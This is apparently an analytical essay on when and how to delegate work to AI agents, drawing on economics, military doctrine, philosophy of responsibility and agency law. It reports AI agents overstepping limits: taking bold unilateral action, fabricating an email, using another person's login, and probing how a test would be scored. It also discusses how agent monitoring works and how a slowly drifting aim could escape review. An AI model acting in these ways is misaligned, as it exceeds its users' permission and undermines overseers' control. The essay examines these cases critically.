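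Oh and colleagues would give the agent's estimate more influence, letting it choose how far to go based partly on earlier delegation and signs of how much the user trusts it. That would spare the technician some tedious confirmations, but it would also let the agent extend its own freedom on the basis of a mistaken guess. It is safer to let such guesses only narrow what the agent does. If the technician seems annoyed by its last order, the agent can start asking first again without any formal change in its permissions. But it shouldn't place a larger order just because it guesses she wouldn't mind. Ferreira's condition that governed behaviour must stay within policy has the same effect.

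Written rules depend on the model following them, so Anthropic also monitors its agents. According to Mint, its most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August 2026. Software checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of the billion decisions it analysed that month. A second system reviewed completed work for problems that develop slowly or across several agents. It flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person. At this volume, people can examine only the most suspicious cases. If an agent gradually adopted an aim nobody gave it, through steps that each looked ordinary, a person would review its work only if it stood out among the 100,000 flagged records.

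Anthropic presents its limits as temporary and expects to let AI systems do more on their own as its trust in their values and behaviour grows. The constitution allows that reporting serious human wrongdoing to outsiders without permission could in principle be compatible with safety, once Claude had tried every other option. For now, Claude should practically rule this out, because Anthropic doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

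### When agents went further

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes tests in which testers gave the model access to a computer's command line, told it to take initiative, and put it in situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong. The model frequently took very bold action, such as locking users out of systems or sending evidence to journalists and the police. In one test, it found signs that a company had falsified the results of a drug trial and emailed the authorities.

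It is hard to say who set the objective in such a case. Nobody had asked the model to expose a fraud, and the people it worked for would certainly have refused permission. But the testers had told it to act boldly in line with its values, and an instruction that broad can cover almost anything a model considers right. Anthropic advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action in ethically doubtful situations, rather than simply concluding that the model had disobeyed. The case shows that it is dangerous to tell an agent to "take initiative" without specifying which tasks it may start.

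Later system cards describe less dramatic behaviour that may matter more in everyday use. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model sometimes went too far to finish a task. When testers asked it to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote one itself and sent it. In another case, it lacked the login it needed, so it found and used someone else's. The user set the objective in both cases, but the model exceeded its permission through a sub-goal. It supplied the missing email or login itself when it should have asked the user.

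The 2026 security incidents seem closer to this second kind. METR's investigation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents found that they were apparently trying mainly to understand how an assigned test would be scored, and it found no sign of a new objective. A ban on unassigned goals does little to prevent such behaviour, because an agent can obey the ban and still do something nobody would have approved when its assigned objective seems to call for it. Limits on sub-goals and side effects address the problem more directly.

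In September 2026, according to press reports, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The reports do not establish that the model had aims of its own, and OpenAI did not need to settle that question to withhold it from customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that by mid-November outside researchers were testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from their own office. None of the six models they tried, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard they expect of an employee.

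## When does it pay to let a subordinate choose the work?

An employer who lets a subordinate choose the work benefits from what the subordinate finds out but gives up some control over the result. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents the standard economic model of this trade-off. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. If a manager has the right to reject a plan but approves it because he knows too little to judge it, whoever wrote the plan has the real authority.

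### Two people looking for a good project

In this example, the plant manager is the principal and the technician is the subordinate. They have several possible projects for next month, and the company will carry out at most one. The projects all look alike at first, and each person would find at least one of them very bad, so neither will choose without more information.

The manager and the technician can each investigate the projects, and each learns either what every project is worth or nothing. The manager succeeds with probability E and the technician with probability e. Greater effort raises these probabilities, but the effort lowers his payoff by g_P(E) and hers by g_A(e). His favourite project is worth B to him, and hers is worth b to her. If the company carries out her favourite, he gets αB on average, and if it carries out his, she gets βb. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and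 1 and measure how closely their interests agree.

If the manager keeps authority, he chooses his own favourite whenever his search succeeds. If only the subordinate's search succeeds, he approves her proposal, because it is worth something to him and a blind choice could be disastrous. If he delegates, her favourite goes ahead whenever her search succeeds, and his goes ahead only if her search fails.

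| | Manager keeps authority | Manager delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's payoff | E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − g_P(E) | e·αB + (1 − e)·E·B − g_P(E) |
| Technician's payoff | E·βb + (1 − E)·e·b − g_A(e) | e·b + (1 − e)·E·βb − g_A(e) |
| Manager's best effort | (1 − αe)B = g_P′(E) | (1 − e)B = g_P′(E) |
| Technician's best effort | (1 − E)b = g_A′(e) | (1 − βE)b = g_A′(e) |

The last two rows follow because each person searches until the burden of a little more effort equals its benefit. When the manager keeps authority, the technician's search matters only if the manager's fails, so its value to her is (1 − E)b. When she has authority, he cannot overrule her, and the value rises to (1 − βE)b. She therefore searches harder, while he searches less.

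### How much agreement is enough?

An example with illustrative figures, not taken from Aghion and Tirole, compares the gain in effort with the loss of control. Suppose each person's favourite project is worth 1 to that person, and the cost of searching is the square of the effort. The technician gets 0.5 from the manager's favourite, and the manager gets α from the technician's. The manager's expected payoff is then 4/(4 − α)² if he keeps authority and 3α/7 + 4/49 if he delegates.

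| What her favourite is worth to him (α) | Her effort if he keeps authority | Her effort if he delegates | His payoff if he keeps authority | His payoff if he delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.327 | 0.296 |
| 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.352 | 0.352 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.416 | 0.467 |

Delegation makes the technician search harder in every row, but this benefits the manager only if he likes what she finds. With these figures, he does better by letting her choose when α is above about 0.63, because he then gains more from her effort than he loses from her choices, even though they still disagree about which project is best.

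The technician also makes some of the decisions when the manager has the right to make them. With α at 0.5 and the manager in charge, her search succeeds and his fails about 16% of the time, and he then approves whatever she proposes. Aghion and Tirole show that subordinates decide in this way more often when a decision is urgent or the manager has many subordinates. They also find that a company does best to give him more subordinates than he can supervise well, because overload keeps him from stifling their initiative, while a mere promise to supervise less would not be credible.

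A manager who keeps authority may also receive less information. Suppose the technician knows something that would make the manager's search easier. If she tells him, he is more likely to find his favourite, worth β to her, and less likely to need her proposal. She gains from telling him only if β is greater than her own chance of success. In the first row of the table that chance is 0.29, so she tells him if his favourite is worth 0.5 to her but keeps quiet if it is worth 0.2.

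### When the subordinate is a machine

In the model, a subordinate searches because she wants her own project to go ahead. If the plant's AI agent takes the technician's place and has nothing at stake, b is zero and the model predicts that it will not search. But the agent searches for as long as the company runs it. The manager can get more searching by paying for more computing time, without giving up any authority.

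The main reason to delegate disappears if an agent works just as hard without authority. Suppose the agent's chance of success is fixed at 3/7, the level the technician reaches when she has authority, and α is 0.9. The manager then gets 0.480 by keeping authority and 0.467 by delegating. He does better by keeping authority at every α below 1, because the agent's effort doesn't fall and he can still overrule the agent when he knows better.

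Everitt and colleagues found that a manager can't fully control a model's effort, but nothing in their tests suggests that giving the model authority would make it try harder.

Aghion and Tirole's other reason to delegate is that people value control over matters that affect them, such as what they wear at work, and may accept lower pay in return. This reason also does not apply to AI agents, because a company does not have to persuade its software to take the job.

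The model assumes that approving a proposal takes no time or effort, but a manager who receives 300 proposals a day cannot examine each one. If he insists on signing all of them, he will approve most of them unread. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system that selects the options and describes their trade-offs can gain real authority even when managers keep the final signature. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) therefore considers it crucial to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

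Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement that suits this situation better. The subordinate may start without approval, and the principal can stop the work later at some cost. Suppose cancelling an order for parts costs the plant 50 euros. The manager lets the order stand if an alternative would have been 20 euros better, but cancels it if the alternative would have been 400 euros better. He can then save his attention for the expensive orders. The arrangement fails if the agent does something irreversible, such as scrapping the old motor.

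The manager must also know roughly how large α is. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) notes that classic models of delegation assume the principal knows the subordinate's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. In the example above, delegating to the technician was better when α was 0.9. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that α is −3 instead, so that the subordinate's favourite would harm the manager three times as much as the manager's own favourite would benefit him. If the manager can neither tell which kind of subordinate he has nor check the proposals, only the average α of 0.51 matters. He then gets 0.328 by keeping authority and 0.300 by delegating, so the one-in-ten chance is enough to reverse the decision.

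Testing can narrow this uncertainty, but a misaligned system may behave well in order to pass. *Friend or Foe* (2025) describes one proposed remedy, which is to give the AI many tasks without letting it know which are tests. This is hard to achieve because some coding models already recognise test environments. The paper's own approach is to limit what a misaligned AI could do by restricting its information and discretion.

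### What happens to the people whose decisions an AI takes over

Giving an AI authority may lead the people around it to work less, and it may not make the AI work any harder. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a principal who can give a decision to a human or to an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants. But the principal may also need the human to put effort into learning what the options are worth, and people have less reason to do that when the AI will decide.

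Aghion and Tirole's conditions illustrate the effect. Suppose an AI finds the manager's favourite project with probability R and then decides, and the company uses the technician's proposal only when the AI finds nothing. With the same costs as before, the technician's best effort is (1 − R)/2. If R is 0.2, she succeeds 40% of the time. If a better AI raises R to 0.4, she succeeds 30% of the time.

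If her favourite is worth 0.9 to the manager, the improvement raises his payoff from 0.488 to 0.562. It would have risen to 0.616 if she had kept searching as before, so her reaction cancels about two fifths of the potential gain. A manager who looks only at the AI's accuracy will overestimate what the improvement is worth.

Athey and colleagues conclude that a principal who wants human effort is more likely to leave the decision with the human and invest less in making the AI reliable, and may even adopt a biased AI. This conclusion is theoretical, but it agrees with Frese and Fay's evidence that people with little control over their jobs show less initiative. A company that lets an agent choose maintenance tasks should therefore check whether its technicians still listen for bad bearings.

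### Obeying the order or acting on the preference

A machine that aims only to satisfy its principal's preferences can still choose badly if it does not know what they are. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this case mathematically. A person and a robot (the paper's word for any autonomous system) have the same goal, but only the person knows what makes an outcome good. In each round the person gives an order, and the robot learns something about the person's preferences from it, then either obeys or does something else. The person makes mistakes, but is more likely to give a better order than a worse one.

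Milli and colleagues define the robot's autonomy advantage as

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

where R is the value of an action to the person and E here means the expected value. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. It can only do better than the person's orders by sometimes disobeying them.

Their main result is that a robot with a correct model of the person never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. The ideal robot considers all the preferences that could explain the orders so far, weights them by their probability, and takes the action that is best on average. Since obeying is always one of its options, it disobeys only when it expects to do better. If the person never makes a mistake, the ideal robot always obeys. Otherwise it gains an advantage, and as it learns more, it increasingly follows only the orders that are right. In simulations,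 the robot's eventual advantage was larger when the person made more mistakes, but the robot learned more slowly because the orders were less informative.

If the manager has always ordered the repair that saves the most bottles for the money, but one hectic Monday orders work on a pump that doesn't need it, the agent may be right to infer that the manager misread the number.

This result no longer holds if the robot's model of the person leaves something out. Suppose pump A is leaking onto a walkway and the manager is worried that somebody will slip, so he tells the agent to repair it. That repair would save 200 bottles and cost 400 euros, while repairing pump B would save 500 bottles and cost 300 euros. If the agent considers only bottles and money, and assumes that he wants to save more bottles and spend less money, repairing pump B is better however he weighs the two. The agent concludes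 that he made a mistake and repairs pump B.

In the simulations, robots whose models left out features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features as well as the right ones obeyed more than necessary but still did better than if they had always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot a model of the person that is too complex rather than too simple.

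They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order but checks whether some set of preferences in its model could explain each order by itself. A complete model should nearly always contain one, so if too many orders remain unexplained, something is probably missing and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were. It could still miss a factor that seldom matters, because ten orders about bearings may never involve a wet walkway.

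Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience. Even their ideal robot chooses only its actions, not its objective, because it judges every action by the person's standard.

Better evidence can improve the robot's model. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports that people differ widely in how well they can state their preferences to an AI, and that showing it their past choices can help. In the model in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people with unusual preferences have the most to lose from delegating, because part of the expected loss is (1 − ρ)²θ², where θ is how far a person's preferences are from the average and ρ is how far the AI adapts to them. If the plant manager's preferences are twice as far from the average as a colleague's, this part of his expected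 loss is four times as large.

### Mission command

Armies have long let subordinates choose tasks under a superior's objective. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, held that no detailed plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to state the main objective and leave the tactics to officers on the spot. German regulations adopted this approach in 1888, and most Western armies now teach a version called mission command.

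The U.S. Army manual *ADP 6-0* (2019) makes the "commander's intent" the limit on a subordinate's initiative. The intent is a statement of the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. A statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. Subordinates should also understand the intent of the commander two levels above them, so that they can adapt when their own orders no longer make sense.

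One of the manual's examples is General Ulysses S. Grant's letter to General William T. Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and do as much damage as he could to the enemy's war resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied that he would also keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, which showed Grant that he understood the purpose of the campaign as well as his own part. Grant set the objective and let Sherman choose his methods, sub-goals and many of his tasks.

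The manual recommends controlling subordinates more tightly when several units have to coordinate closely, as in an air assault, and more loosely in a pursuit.

Mission command does not transfer formal authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because a commander can still countermand a subordinate. It is closer to another arrangement they describe, where a superior builds a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Such a reputation takes time to build and is easy to damage. According to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend said before the manual's revision that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Some saw a large difference between principle and practice.

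### An AI agent with a mission

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending mission command to machines. Following a 2020 assessment, they rate how far each of its main principles applies to machines. The last column of the table applies the principles to the bottling plant.

| Principle | Applies to machines? | What the plant's agent would need |
|---|---|---|
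| Competence | Yes | A good record on this line, including unusual faults |
| Mutual trust | No | Evidence that gives the manager confidence in it |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Current information about orders, safety and the state of the line |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | The reason for its mandate and a description of success |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | A result and limits that it interprets as the manager does |
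| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | The ability to change tasks when the plan no longer fits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | A limit on the losses it may risk |

The lack of mutual trust matters less with an agent than with a soldier. Soldiers show more initiative when they believe their commander will support their decisions, but an agent does not need this encouragement to search. The rating for risk acceptance seems too high. Hepworth and colleagues argue that machines can quantify risk, but a machine's estimate covers only the risks included in its model, as the example of the leaking pump shows.

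An agent would also have to object to a bad order. Under the Army manual, subordinates should contradict their superiors when they have reason to. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that AI agents may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request, because they tend to please the user and follow instructions.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional story. A commander orders a driverless vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital by a partly covered route, and to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify him and recommend what to do. It repeats the main points of the order back to him and sets off. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down, which adds 2–3%, within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports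 this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the message reaches him, and the soldier gets to surgery.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as what one would expect of a good human subordinate. But the vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could correct it, and the detour was right because they wrote the story that way. If the commander had known of another unit hiding beside the detour, the same decision could have given away that unit's position. Like Milli and colleagues' robot, the vehicle was acting on preferences it had inferred from a few orders. But stopping at the tree could have killed the soldier, so requiring the vehicle to always wait for approval would not have been safe either.

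The commander could have avoided the problem by saying in advance what the vehicle should do if it lost contact. A plant manager might similarly write that the agent's work is meant to deliver Friday's orders without injuring anybody, and that the agent may choose any repair on the filling line costing up to 500 euros or stopping the line for up to 20 minutes. The agent needs his approval for anything larger. If a machine is overheating and he does not answer within ten minutes, the agent may stop the line but not restart it.

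The limits can change as the agent builds up a record. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes continually adjusting an AI's authority by Bayesian learning, which means revising a probability as evidence comes in. Suppose the manager initially treats every success rate for the agent's choices as equally likely. After 20 good repairs out of 20, the probability that the next will be good is 21/22, or about 95%. That might justify raising the limit for repairs from 500 to 800 euros, but it is very little evidence about whether the agent should choose the plant's suppliers.

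## Who answers for work done on instruction, and for work nobody ordered?

If a tool acts only on instruction, whoever instructs it answers for what it does. If a plant manager tells an AI agent to order a 40-millimetre bearing for a motor that takes a 45, he has to explain the delay, because he chose the part and the agent only sent the order. People already treat spreadsheets and cranes this way, and the rule is fair as long as the instruction specifies everything that matters.

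Many instructions don't specify which actions to take. Suppose a manager tells an agent to "keep the line running tonight, whatever it takes". A jam sensor keeps stopping the conveyor, so the agent switches the sensor off, and a pile of bottles later crashes onto the floor. The manager never mentioned the sensor, but he is still responsible, for carelessness rather than for a wrong choice, because he gave an order without limits to a system that could change the safety settings.

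If the design is at fault, the person who answers may have given no instruction. Matthias described the usual division in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The operator answers for a machine that works as its manufacturer specified, because he can learn from the operating manual what to expect and so has control. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer answers. Somebody who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

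### The bearing nobody reported

This time the technician is at the other end of the building when the bearing starts to fail on Tuesday. The agent has the vibration reading, but the company allows only people to take the initiative. The agent therefore analyses readings when somebody asks and otherwise stays silent. Nobody asks, and on Thursday the bearing seizes, bottles burst, and flying glass cuts a visiting lorry driver.

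Nobody told the agent to ignore the bearing, so the injury can't be traced to an instruction. The agent acted as a tool, which leaves the people to answer for the injury. The technician may answer if regular rounds were part of her mandate and she skipped them. The manager may answer if he gave nobody the job of looking at the readings, and the owners may answer if they cut the maintenance staff until nobody had time. The company reserved initiative for people, which also made them answerable for every problem that nobody noticed.

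This duty must have limits. We normally blame people only for missing what they could and should have noticed, and a technician cannot ask about each of 10,000 readings a day. A company that doesn't let its agent report faults unasked must therefore either blame people for faults they had no realistic chance of finding, or accept that nobody answers for a fault recorded in its own files.

Allowing the agent to raise the alarm unasked makes the duty easier to carry out, though it doesn't remove the problem. If the agent is set to report vibration above 5 mm/s, the engineer who chose that figure can defend it. If a language model judges each case, the company can test the model on old faults before relying on it. After an accident, a record of the kind Ferreira recommends would also show whether the agent had overlooked the bearing or judged it harmless.

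### Asking for a result without asking for the method

People who give vague instructions may not have thought about the details, or may prefer not to spell them out. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people ask for more cheating when they can leave the method to a machine.

Participants rolled a die ten times in private and received one cent for each point reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

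| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Chose one of three data sets, with honest, partly inflated or all-six reports | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

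People who turn a dial towards profit don't have to put a lie into words, as they would if they wrote the rule "if I roll a two, report a six". Köbis and colleagues think the vaguer methods let people profit from cheating and still think of themselves as honest. But honesty also fell with explicit rules, which the researchers had not predicted, so delegating the report may make cheating easier even when people have to spell it out.

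A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, regardless of which method the researchers offered, and their honesty rates were similar to those in the first study. The first study is better evidence about the methods because its participants did not choose whether to delegate. The percentages depend on how dial settings are classified, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers directly.

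The participants with the dial set the objective and let the machine choose the means, and they asked for honesty least often. This challenges the view that people remain properly responsible when they delegate in this way.

In later experiments, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for language models. About a quarter asked for some dishonesty. In the die-rolling task, the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a tax task, where hiding income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, people intended slightly more cheating when they instructed machines.

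The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for complete cheating, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current ones may behave differently. When the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of each user's instructions, the models' compliance fell more than it did with a general reminder about fairness.

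A human subordinate can protect others from a bad instruction by refusing it. If an AI agent is less likely to refuse, the outcome depends more on the person who gives the instruction, and "I only asked for more profit" should count for less as an excuse.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued that neither the operator nor the manufacturer can justly be held responsible for what some machines do. A person is responsible only if she has control, meaning that she knows the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives in light of them. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is in use, so its maker cannot predict what it will do and its operator cannot look it up in a manual.

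One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The programmers can say that the method was sound and that the lift learned this behaviour after they delivered it. They could not have removed such errors in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias thought society could not do without such machines and therefore faced a "responsibility gap", a growing number of harms for which it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible.

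The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out afterwards who was responsible for what.

The obvious reply is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine. A dog owner answers for leaving the gate open because he knows that dogs bite, even if he doesn't know whom his dog will bite. Matthias partly anticipated this reply. He allowed that a manufacturer may answer for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, but said that there might have been no safer system to choose. That is plausible for a spacecraft on Mars, which cannot wait for radio signals from Earth. It is much less plausible for a bottling plant, where the manager decides what limits to set and can usually give the agent a smaller budget or require approval before it stops the line.

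The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a special responsibility gap. He argues that holding somebody responsible covers several practices, including demanding reasons and trying to change future behaviour, and that these can adapt to new technology. Another philosopher, Maximilian Kiener, argues that people can fill the gap by taking responsibility. A company might acknowledge what its agent did, explain it and pay for the damage, although nobody there was at fault. Insurance can cover the cost, as it does for many accidents that are nobody's fault.

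These replies deal with different parts of the problem. Insurance can pay the driver's medical bills without anybody explaining why the glass flew. A good log can show how the accident happened without showing that anyone deserves blame. Sometimes nobody will, just as nobody does when a careful driver skids on ice no one could have seen. I see little reason to call that a gap if the victim is compensated and somebody has the job of preventing a repetition. The troubling cases are those where a company arranges its work so that nobody has that job.

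### Control without a decision each time

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to specify the control that people need in order to remain responsible. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which some participants wanted a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rejected this as a general requirement, because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every decision but controls very little. A person can also control a system without being present when it acts, if two conditions hold.

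They call the first condition tracking. The system's behaviour has to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have acted differently if the reasons or facts had been different. One of their examples is a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was reacting to the snow behind the wolves, so it would have failed on a husky in the snow. The plant's agent might similarly seem to stop the conveyor whenever somebody gets too close. If it has actually learned to detect orange safety vests, it will not stop for a visitor in a grey coat.

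The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person also has to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. It isn't enough for two people to have half of this understanding each. In one example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody satisfies the condition, so there is a responsibility gap even though everyone means well.

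Tracing can place responsibility at an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he answers for having started to drink when he knew he would be driving. A pilot should check that a cockpit system will let him do his duty before he depends on it. If he could have checked and did not, he may answer for an accident he can no longer prevent. The same reasoning applies to the manager when the bearing fails. By Thursday he can no longer do anything, but months earlier he could have asked how anybody would find out about a failing bearing.

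Neither condition requires a person to set every objective. If the agent sets itself the target of halving stoppages, drops it when it starts to endanger people, and works under a manager who understands what the agent can do, the plant may still be under meaningful human control. An agent that goes on inspecting a supplier's deliveries after everyone has forgotten the reason fails the tracking condition, even if a person ordered the inspections.

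The theory leaves open, among other things, whose reasons are relevant and how reliably a system has to respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about these points, and that control does not make an action good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it, and that control is why she is culpable.

It is also harder to show that the conditions hold for a language-model agent with a broad mandate than for a weapon with one function. The company can test tracking by changing the facts, for example by checking whether the agent still orders a bearing when one is already in the storeroom. But such tests cover only the changes somebody thought of.

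### The person nearest the machine

The public does not always blame the people who had control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines the aftermath of several accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that were cooling an overheating reactor. News reports and official statements emphasised human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began.

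The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were in a similar position in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving them to fly the plane manually at night. They responded wrongly to a stall, and all 228 people on board died. The press concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automatic systems, so they had little practice at taking over when those systems stopped.

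Elish does not claim that the operators were faultless. Her evidence comes from a few well-known accidents, so it cannot show how often such misplaced blame occurs. In one of her cases, the press blamed the computer rather than the operators after the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By then, investigators had studied the accidents for months, and the technicians had no way to see the fault.

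In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking, and the safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors charged her, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

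The company requires the shift supervisor to countersign the plant agent's work orders but gives him no right to refuse them, so it has deliberately made him a crumple zone. His signature makes him look in control, but its only effect is to establish in advance that the owners will blame him if an order causes harm.

### Who can make a promise?

Enterprise ontology, a theory developed by the Dutch computer scientist Jan Dietz, describes an organisation as a network of commitments between people. In *Enterprise Ontology*, Dietz and Mulder argue that only people make decisions, even when computers do the calculations. Their example is a judge who uses software to work out how much alimony a divorced person should pay. Nobody owes the amount it calculates until the judge decides that it is right. Her decision counts because society gave her the authority to make it and can hold her to account.

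The basic unit in this theory is a transaction between two people. *Revisiting the DEMO Transaction Pattern with the Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO)* (2017) describes one person starting a conversation to delegate a goal and another accepting the request. When the manager asks the technician to replace a bearing by Friday and she agrees, she has made a commitment, and on Friday he can ask whether she kept it.

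Dietz and Mulder treat roles in an organisation as units of authority and responsibility. If only people can have authority and responsibility, software never fills a role in its own right, however much of the work it does. On this view, when the plant's agent sends the message "bearing will be replaced by Friday", the message is a promise only if some person in the company takes responsibility for it. An agent that starts work without an order also makes no commitment of its own, and acts either within a commitment that a person already had or outside all of them.

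Dietz and Mulder's claim that only people decide is partly a matter of definition, because they use "decide" for an act that someone can be called on to justify. They grant that a society could declare androids equal social players, but people would have to make and justify that decision. Their argument is therefore more about the standing people give machines than about what machines can do.

Under the theory, the judge may also get more credit than she deserves. If she accepts every figure the program produces, she has what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but the program has the real authority. The theory is still useful for finding gaps. Whenever the agent sends a message that commits the company, the manager can ask who holds the role behind it. If he can't name anyone, the company has made a promise that no particular person will keep.

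### Software that starts work, in law

Courts have long had to decide when an employer answers for work it did not order. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the rules US courts apply, uses "agent" for a person or organisation that acts for a principal. The agent may do what the principal has asked and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. A technician told to get the line ready for Friday's order may therefore fetch the parts she needs without asking. If she learns that the customer has cancelled, she cannot reasonably carry on just because nobody withdrew the instruction.

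An employer is liable for harm that an employee wrongfully causes within the scope of employment. That scope includes assigned work and other conduct subject to the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. So if the technician decides on her own to repair a bearing and carelessly injures a visitor, the company will normally be liable. It normally will not be liable if she carelessly injures someone while using the company van to move her own furniture.

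She also has a duty to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that matter to her work for the company. A technician who hears the bearing failing and keeps quiet breaches that duty. The duty doesn't apply to an AI agent that stores the reading and sends no alert, because it isn't legally an agent. The *Restatement*'s commentary calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways that neither the designer nor the user expected.

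This extends the simple rule about tools to software that acts without an instruction. But treating software as an instrument can leave the injured lorry driver worse off than if an employee had injured him. When an employee is careless, the company pays even if it did nothing wrong itself. Software cannot be negligent in the legal sense, so the driver would usually have to show that the company used it carelessly or that the product was defective. If the company chose a well-tested agent and supervised it properly, he might get no compensation. The responsibility gap is most real here, and making companies pay for their software's mistakes as they do for their employees' would largely close it.

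Contracts cause less difficulty. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to initiate an action, or respond to one, without review by an individual. Such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions. So when the plant's agent orders a bearing at 3:10 a.m., the company cannot refuse to pay merely because no employee knew about the order. The drafters' comments describe the program as a tool with no will of its own. The drafters also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously as well as automatically, and left it to the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

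Some companies have tried to avoid responsibility for what their software does. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars a similar defence. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not make defendants automatically liable. They may still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that somebody else was partly at fault.

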